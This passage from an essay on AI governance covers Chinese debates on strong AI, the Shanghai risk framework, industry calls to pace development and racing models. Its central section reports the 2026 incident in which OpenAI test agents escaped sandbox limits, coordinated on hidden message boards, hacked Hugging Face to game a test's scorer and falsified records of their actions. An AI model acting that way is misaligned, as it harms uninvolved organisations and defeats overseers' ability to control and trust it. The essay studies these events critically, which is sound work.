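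Fu Xiaolan, a psychologist, objected that an AI meant to live and work with people as a counterpart would seem to need self-consciousness. Zhou replied that programs can exhibit emotions without having any. This answers Fu well but creates a problem for Zhou's own position, because a machine that can act as though it has feelings can also act as though it wants to stay switched on. Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch to get its reward, without being self-aware. A ban on self-aware machines would therefore still allow an unaware machine that no one could stop.

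Zhou's argument can still hold despite this objection if his rule covers any machine that people might be unable to control. The argument then depends on whether researchers can separate useful, narrow AI from work that leads to strong AI.

Liu (2021), in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*, written at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, treats weak and strong AI as separate paradigms and offers a way to tell which one a piece of research belongs to. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, is clearly weak AI, because it does not gain unrelated abilities such as negotiating contracts, however accurate it becomes. Zhou has also proposed a way of organising such programs, called "learnware", according to Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*. Developers would offer trained models in a market, each with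 a specification, and users would look for a suitable one instead of building their own. Like Drexler's proposal for many separate services, this could give people most of what they want from AI without one general system.

The history of language models suggests that the separation is hard to maintain. In June 2017, seven months before Zhou's essay, researchers at Google published the transformer, which they had tested mainly on machine translation, a narrow and useful task. Other researchers then trained the same design on far more text, and it became the basis of the general systems that companies now sell as agents. A researcher who improved the transformer in 2017 could truthfully have said she was working on translation. Even learnware might not stay narrow, since a program that could find and combine the right models for any request would be fairly general.

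Zhou's rule is hard to apply to methods, because their inventors do not control what others build with them. It is easier to apply to large projects. A laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one model on every kind of text, then gives it tools and long tasks, knows that it is building a general-purpose system. The few managers who decide whether to start such a project can refuse.

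The panel also shows why restraint should not depend on a forecast. Its chair, Lin Huimin, said that only humans could design and write programs, because it has been proved that computers cannot generate them automatically from arbitrary requirements. That proof, like the theorem about containing superintelligence, limits the general case but does not rule out success in many particular cases, and companies now sell systems that write programs. Tan's view that general AI was impossible gives no protection if he was wrong. Zhou's strongest claim, that researchers should hold back even if strong AI were possible, does not depend on a forecast.

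Zhou told the People's Daily that aeroplanes fly higher and farther than birds but cannot give birth to "little airplanes". He was comparing machines with the living things that inspire them. Self-reproduction is also a useful test of when an AI system is no longer an ordinary tool, and some companies now want their AI to reproduce by designing its own successors.

Zhou's position is uncommon among prominent Chinese scientists. Liu and colleagues, who include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, want China to prepare for strong AI. They propose assessing a system's abilities, motives and behaviour, strictly limiting its basic values, and training more people to research strong AI. This training could backfire, since people who learn to make strong AI safe also learn much about how to build it. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, urged China to explore several routes to general-purpose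 AI at once, including models of human thought and methods that need little data, according to CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*.

Many other people in China seem to agree with them. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) reported a survey in which most participants said that strong AI should be developed, although most also saw an existential risk in it. They may have felt little urgency, since more of them expected strong AI to arrive after 2050 than before.

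### Zeng Yi and the Shanghai statement

Zeng Yi, who directs the centre behind that survey, is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the name OpenAI gave the team it dissolved. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He told the UN Security Council that people had not yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades.

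Zeng attributes much of the problem to people. Wasil and Durgin report that in 2023 he suggested a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other forms of life. But a superintelligence would not necessarily learn its morals from our example, and even if people behaved well, we would still need a way to stop it. Zeng made a more practical point in 2019, when he told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term effects of what they create. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later described the same failing as a gap in active responsibility.

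Scientists like Zeng can influence policy in China. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram points out that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi Jinping and that researchers' ideas help shape it. Leading institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But neither the association nor Zeng's institute is a regulator, and neither has publicly stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

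Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. That year they warned of a serious risk that future systems might escape human control altogether, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They recommended setting red lines and immediately shutting down any AI system that crossed them, along with all its copies. They also asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants drafted a statement on what the red lines should be. According to ChinaTalk, the participants included Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 national principles.

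The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was more urgent. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, said that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They wanted developers to test models thoroughly, submit them to outside evaluation and give strong assurances of safety before releasing them. They also called on governments to agree on red lines they can verify, and on researchers to work on systems that are safe by design.

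The statement places the burden of proof on developers, which fits the argument for control. But scientists signed it as individuals, so it doesn't bind any company or government.

### Companies that wait for the regulator

Two months later, in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that artificial general intelligence was now certain and was only a starting point. The final aim, he said, was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

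Alibaba was already spending 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on computing infrastructure, and Wu said it would spend more. Alibaba also rents computing power to other companies, so a race to build larger models increases demand for one of its main products. The industry league that helped release the Beijing AI Principles had listed Alibaba as a member, but the principles put no limit on trying to build AI that surpasses human intelligence and only encouraged research into its risks.

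The seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, including Zeng, found in July 2026 that none of Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek had published a safety framework. They thought the companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not the companies' own leadership. They also said that complete deference to the government, as a strategy for highly advanced AI, was "complete passivity". The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with safety research and arrangements for dealing with incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. It lists no progress for DeepSeek.

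Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai has the least excuse for leaving safety to its government. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which it would not have needed to do if it had fully deferred to the government. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

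Some Chinese commentators distrust this kind of criticism. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies, argues that American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" presents US technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The companies may well benefit from being seen that way. But Chinese scientists and officials have described loss of control in their own documents, so Alibaba cannot dismiss the worry as an American idea.

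There is a better case for deference. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI head Brian Tse, notes that Chinese regulations require tests before deployment. A law can also bind a company's domestic rivals, so none loses customers by obeying it. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its promise partly because it could not make others keep a similar one. It is also reasonable to doubt whether a company's managers should decide what risks everyone else must run.

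China's regulator has few binding rules for companies on loss of control. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research and development. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the measures would not cover the test, though other laws would cover the hacking.

China has announced that it will draft an AI law, but nobody yet knows how strict it will be. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, opposes letting "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮) drive early, strict regulation of all AI. It argues that the law should vary with an AI's stage of development, ability and setting. This is sensible for most AI. For superhuman AI, though, legislators could wait until the danger is plain, and companies could put off acting until there is a law.

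Deferring to the government can also leave it uninformed. If a developer's managers regard loss of control as the government's problem, they may never run the test that would give the government evidence to act on.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer now led by Zhou Bowen, and Concordia AI published more detailed rules. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets two thresholds, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an unacceptable risk.

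| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green (below the yellow line) | Deploy the model with routine monitoring |
| Yellow (between the lines) | Strengthen safeguards and deploy only under controlled conditions |
| Red (beyond the red line) | Suspend deployment, development or both |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where it will operate, the source of the threat (such as a criminal or the model itself), and the abilities needed to cause the harm. A model that can copy itself might therefore pose little risk on an isolated computer but a serious risk with internet access.

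The laboratory tested recent models in seven areas, including hacking, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models entered the yellow zone for deception or self-replication, and most models entered it for persuasion. In February 2026 the laboratory added harder hacking scenarios, an experiment on the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues had found, and a study of how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. The last study is especially useful for control because it is relevant to Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning after release.

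Zhou Bowen wants safety and capability to advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It is unclear how anyone would measure both on the same scale, which is also a problem for Sutskever's promise to keep safety ahead. The red line is more practical because it marks the point at which a developer should suspend work, though somebody at the laboratory must still have the authority to suspend it. The framework is voluntary, so Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek could adopt it without a new law.

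## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: control and responsibility in practice

Shanghai AI Laboratory's red line works only if someone notices when a system crosses it. In summer 2026, OpenAI's staff had several chances to suspend a test before the agents taking it broke into Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

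### From May to August

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure everything they could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal service asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and gradually they came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but OpenAI did not yet understand what it meant.

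On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Security staff found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

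Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only because they had also been attacking its research systems, which set off an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face, staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

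### What the agents were after

On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board, but about 700 of those that did, more than half, went on to attack Hugging Face.

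Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and not to steal the test's answers, as early accounts had suggested. The test's designers had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but after reading a published paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have handed in the flags they already had.

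OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online, but both accounts describe cheating on a test. OpenAI also found strong evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

The records of the agents' reasoning show some hesitation. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents called the attack unethical and left. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

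There is little sign that the agents acted out of malice, but that is only partly reassuring. By DeepMind's definitions, the attack was misalignment rather than a mistake, because several agents wrote that it was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

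### Who could have stopped the tests?

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, when a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Eight days later, when the service had failed, the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

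People at OpenAI had therefore seen the warning signs in late May and again in June, but the people who decided what to do in July did not know about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this split between knowledge and responsibility.

The on-call staff had some excuse. A hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alarm can easily seem routine. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, even given what OpenAI knew at the time. Staff had just found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they responded by closing the gaps the agents had used. That would be reasonable for an ordinary software fault, but these agents had been trained to look for new gaps. Matthias's responsibility gap does not excuse the decision to resume, because it was an ordinary human decision.

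OpenAI was able to shut the tests down, and staff began doing so within hours of understanding the alarm of 19 July. But the shutdown was incomplete. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that all work with the family of models responsible for the attack had stopped. It then found another version of the model that it had not known was running, which it had to shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. Monitors page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is an improvement because responders would now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI has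 set a numerical limit and has used its ability to stop a run, but its published account does not name anyone who was responsible for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

### Who outside could check?

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first outsider to check OpenAI's agents. It noticed the attack, contained it and told the public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI to release the agents' records so that all researchers could study them, according to The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026).

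OpenAI gave access to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt instead. It first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice and gave them more data, for six days in total. Unlike the METR staff who had examined Anthropic's data, they could publish what they found. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

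The terms still gave OpenAI considerable control over the outside investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, could remove any non-public information, and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. Most importantly, their review excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, and the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' actions but must rely mostly on OpenAI for information about what its managers did.

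METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that an investigation could take weeks or months, and that the company may have trained its next model by then.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review. The committee's power to halt releases did not help prevent the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage.

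### Did people keep pace?

The agents posted about ten messages or files a minute, day and night, for roughly five days. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about 24 eight-hour working days to review them all. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face faced tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

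People relied on AI to study AI. Hugging Face used another company's open model to work out what had happened, and Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Analyzing an attack that lasted three days already required this help, and Christiano expects the dependence to grow.

OpenAI says that the monitors it now uses, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors were not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this attack happened, which makes this attack easier to catch than a new one.

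The third question for institutions is mainly about AI building AI, which did not happen here, but the attack shows how the same problem can arise between training a model and testing it. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents in training could use the first message board and reach the internet. A later review found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The training had rewarded some of those attempts. OpenAI thus began testing the model's ability to hack before it understood what the model had learned. This was the "review debt" that Rosenbacke and colleagues want to catch, and Hugging Face bore the consequences.

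### What OpenAI accepted, and what it paused

OpenAI accepted that "this incident should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Even if he is right, people can also be liable for carelessness.

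The company also halted some of its own work. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run as well. On 26 August OpenAI said that this run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI itself decided whether it was sufficient.

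After the restart, on 20 September, another agent in training got past its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the release planned for October because of the same kind of fault that appeared in July, which counts against the view that companies always put sales first.

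Governments have begun their own inquiries. Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the breach, Axios reported, and an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was examining several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's inquiry had started before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Unlike the METR researchers, these investigators may be able to demand documents that a company would prefer to withhold, including those on who approved the 7 July restart.

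### Incidents elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. That is a low rate, but Anthropic found the incidents only because a competitor's disclosure had prompted it to look. Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training, according to Kahn (2026). ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reported that Meta had made a similar admission about its own AI.

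Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI had delayed disclosing another case, in which agents had used an old German wiki as a message board. Independent researchers discovered the activity and estimated that there were about 18,000 messages. When a moderator tried to delete their pages, the agents reportedly created new ones faster than he could remove them.

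In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, the government learned on 10 September of access that had taken place in June, at least ten weeks earlier. By comparison, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself and had the technical skill to investigate it. A small website or government office may have neither the skill nor the staff, and would then depend on the developer to discover the access and report it promptly.

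### Loss of control or bad management?

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly and co-chaired by Bengio, published a brief on the attack. The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its default interpretation was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with the models. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

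OpenAI's view has moved in the same direction. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The case for calling the attack a management failure is strong. People set impossible tasks, turned off safeguards, left the monitors off and resumed the tests too soon. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. That such ordinary measures could make so much difference suggests that human carelessness played a part. Eryk Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible,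 criticised the UN panel's previous report for neglecting human decisions. It did, however, endorse the report's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

But bad management explains only why the agents succeeded and why nobody stopped them for so long, not why they tried. No one told them to attack Hugging Face, and some continued after writing that they should not. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the mitigating facts, including the disabled safeguards and a test that naturally invited hacking, and still calls the attack misalignment. In a sense, the agents were only trying to pass a test, as OpenAI had told them to, but people worried about misalignment have always expected it to look like that. Even the hundredfold improvement has limits, since it would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had started the main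 message board.

The two explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different remedy. If OpenAI only tightens its security, its models will still look for ways around it, and if it only improves its training, it will have to trust that the training worked. By the UN panel's definition, OpenAI lost control of these agents for several days, since it was neither directing nor constraining them. It could still stop them, and did so soon after it understood what they were doing. It lacked institutional control because the people with the authority to stop the tests did not have the information they needed to do so.

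The panel concluded that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. In its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. That caution is right because the attack is limited evidence either way about superhuman systems. It involved a few models from one company, working on impossible tasks with their safeguards off, so it cannot show how often better-run systems would misbehave. The agents were also clumsy, misjudging how the test was scored and getting in each other's way. They were trying to get a passing grade, and even Christiano sees no ambition for a complete takeover in their actions.

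The attack does not show whether a more capable system would have better judgement about what its users want or would make fewer mistakes in pursuing something they do not want. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents wrote down their plans in readable words, and OpenAI's new monitors depend on agents continuing to do so.

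## The calls to slow down: can one laboratory act alone?

OpenAI stopped much of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, then decided by itself when to start again. By that summer many people who build AI were saying that the whole industry should slow down, and most of them said no company could do it alone. If they are right, it seems unfair to blame any single laboratory for carrying on, though a laboratory that wants to carry on has an obvious motive to believe them.

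### From a research agenda to a ban

The first well-known appeal was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute drafted and more than 150 people signed in January 2015, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind. They called for research on how to gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. An attached list of research priorities included control, meaning whether people could still fix a system they had built wrongly. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and any company could agree to all their requests without changing its plans.

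In a letter published in March 2023, the institute went further and asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory announced a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

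The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Requiring public support would give the public a veto, which no company's safety policy does. The ban could last a very long time if it depends on scientific consensus, because AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely.

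### The appeals of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said that several well-resourced laboratories would have to agree on what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who would oversee it. Dawn quoted the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory was "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would only change who was in the lead.

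Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took up the idea on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools with which people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 soon afterwards according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

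The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) found it careful and slightly vague. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may explain some of the care. The company's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Some employees were blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

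The employees wanted the government to act first, but five state legislators wanted the companies to. The five had sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with terms that third parties could verify. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

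Days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the race to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build it first because the company believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Chivers also reported, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, that Paul Christiano was among the researchers who backed Coxon's warning.

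Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI was now speeding up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a more capable group could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
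2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is legally awkward, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei says parts of it will need government support. He says "pacing" means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

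Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would change much less than Amodei wanted, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model OpenAI never meant to release. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry had no need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

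Two days after the essay, Microsoft AI opened its draft code of conduct to six weeks of public comment. Under the draft, its models must accept correction and shutdown, and must never expand their scope without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. These properties would be valuable if Microsoft can train its models to have them, but all four rules constrain the models, and a company could follow them however fast it develops AI.

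The White House accord of 29 September does not deal with speed either. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who came to the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Each company that signed promised four layers of oversight:

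- controls on what its models can do and whether they are aligned, which should also keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can presumably choose its own. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories still committed to the controls whether or not a law ever requires them. If they keep their word, every leading American laboratory will at least have someone outside the company checking its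 safeguards.

Alexandr Wang of Meta said in a statement on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. He did not say which actions. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated deal with China.

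### What had changed by December

The laboratories have made most progress on the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that the promise was not being fully kept. He said the laboratories were letting evaluators in without giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, the evaluators Amodei describes would verify, report and advise, but would have no power to stop a training run.

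Governments have taken one small step towards the international tools that the employees wanted: a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Pacing frontier development is still a proposal. Amodei now wants a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way of pacing frontier development. Mowshowitz supports the required risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them.

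### Why a race makes caution expensive

Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Carl Shulman, turned the worry about racing into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

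A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

Say there are two teams, they know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

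*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can add to the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. So evaluators should probably report on a company's precautions but not its technical progress.

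For laboratories that talk about extinction, an important assumption in the model is that a disaster scores 0, the same as losing to a rival when enmity is at its maximum of 1. The most hostile team is therefore indifferent between a disaster and a competitor's success. Few people would admit to such indifference, and the result changes if a disaster counts as much worse than losing.

### Two laboratories

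Suppose laboratories A and B each choose to be cautious or fast. If both are cautious, each gains 3. If only one is fast, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both are fast, each gains 2. Speed also brings a chance of a catastrophe that would reduce each laboratory's gain by *L*. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Choices | A's gain | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected result if *L* = 10 | If *L* = 30 |
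|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A fast, B cautious | 4 | 5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
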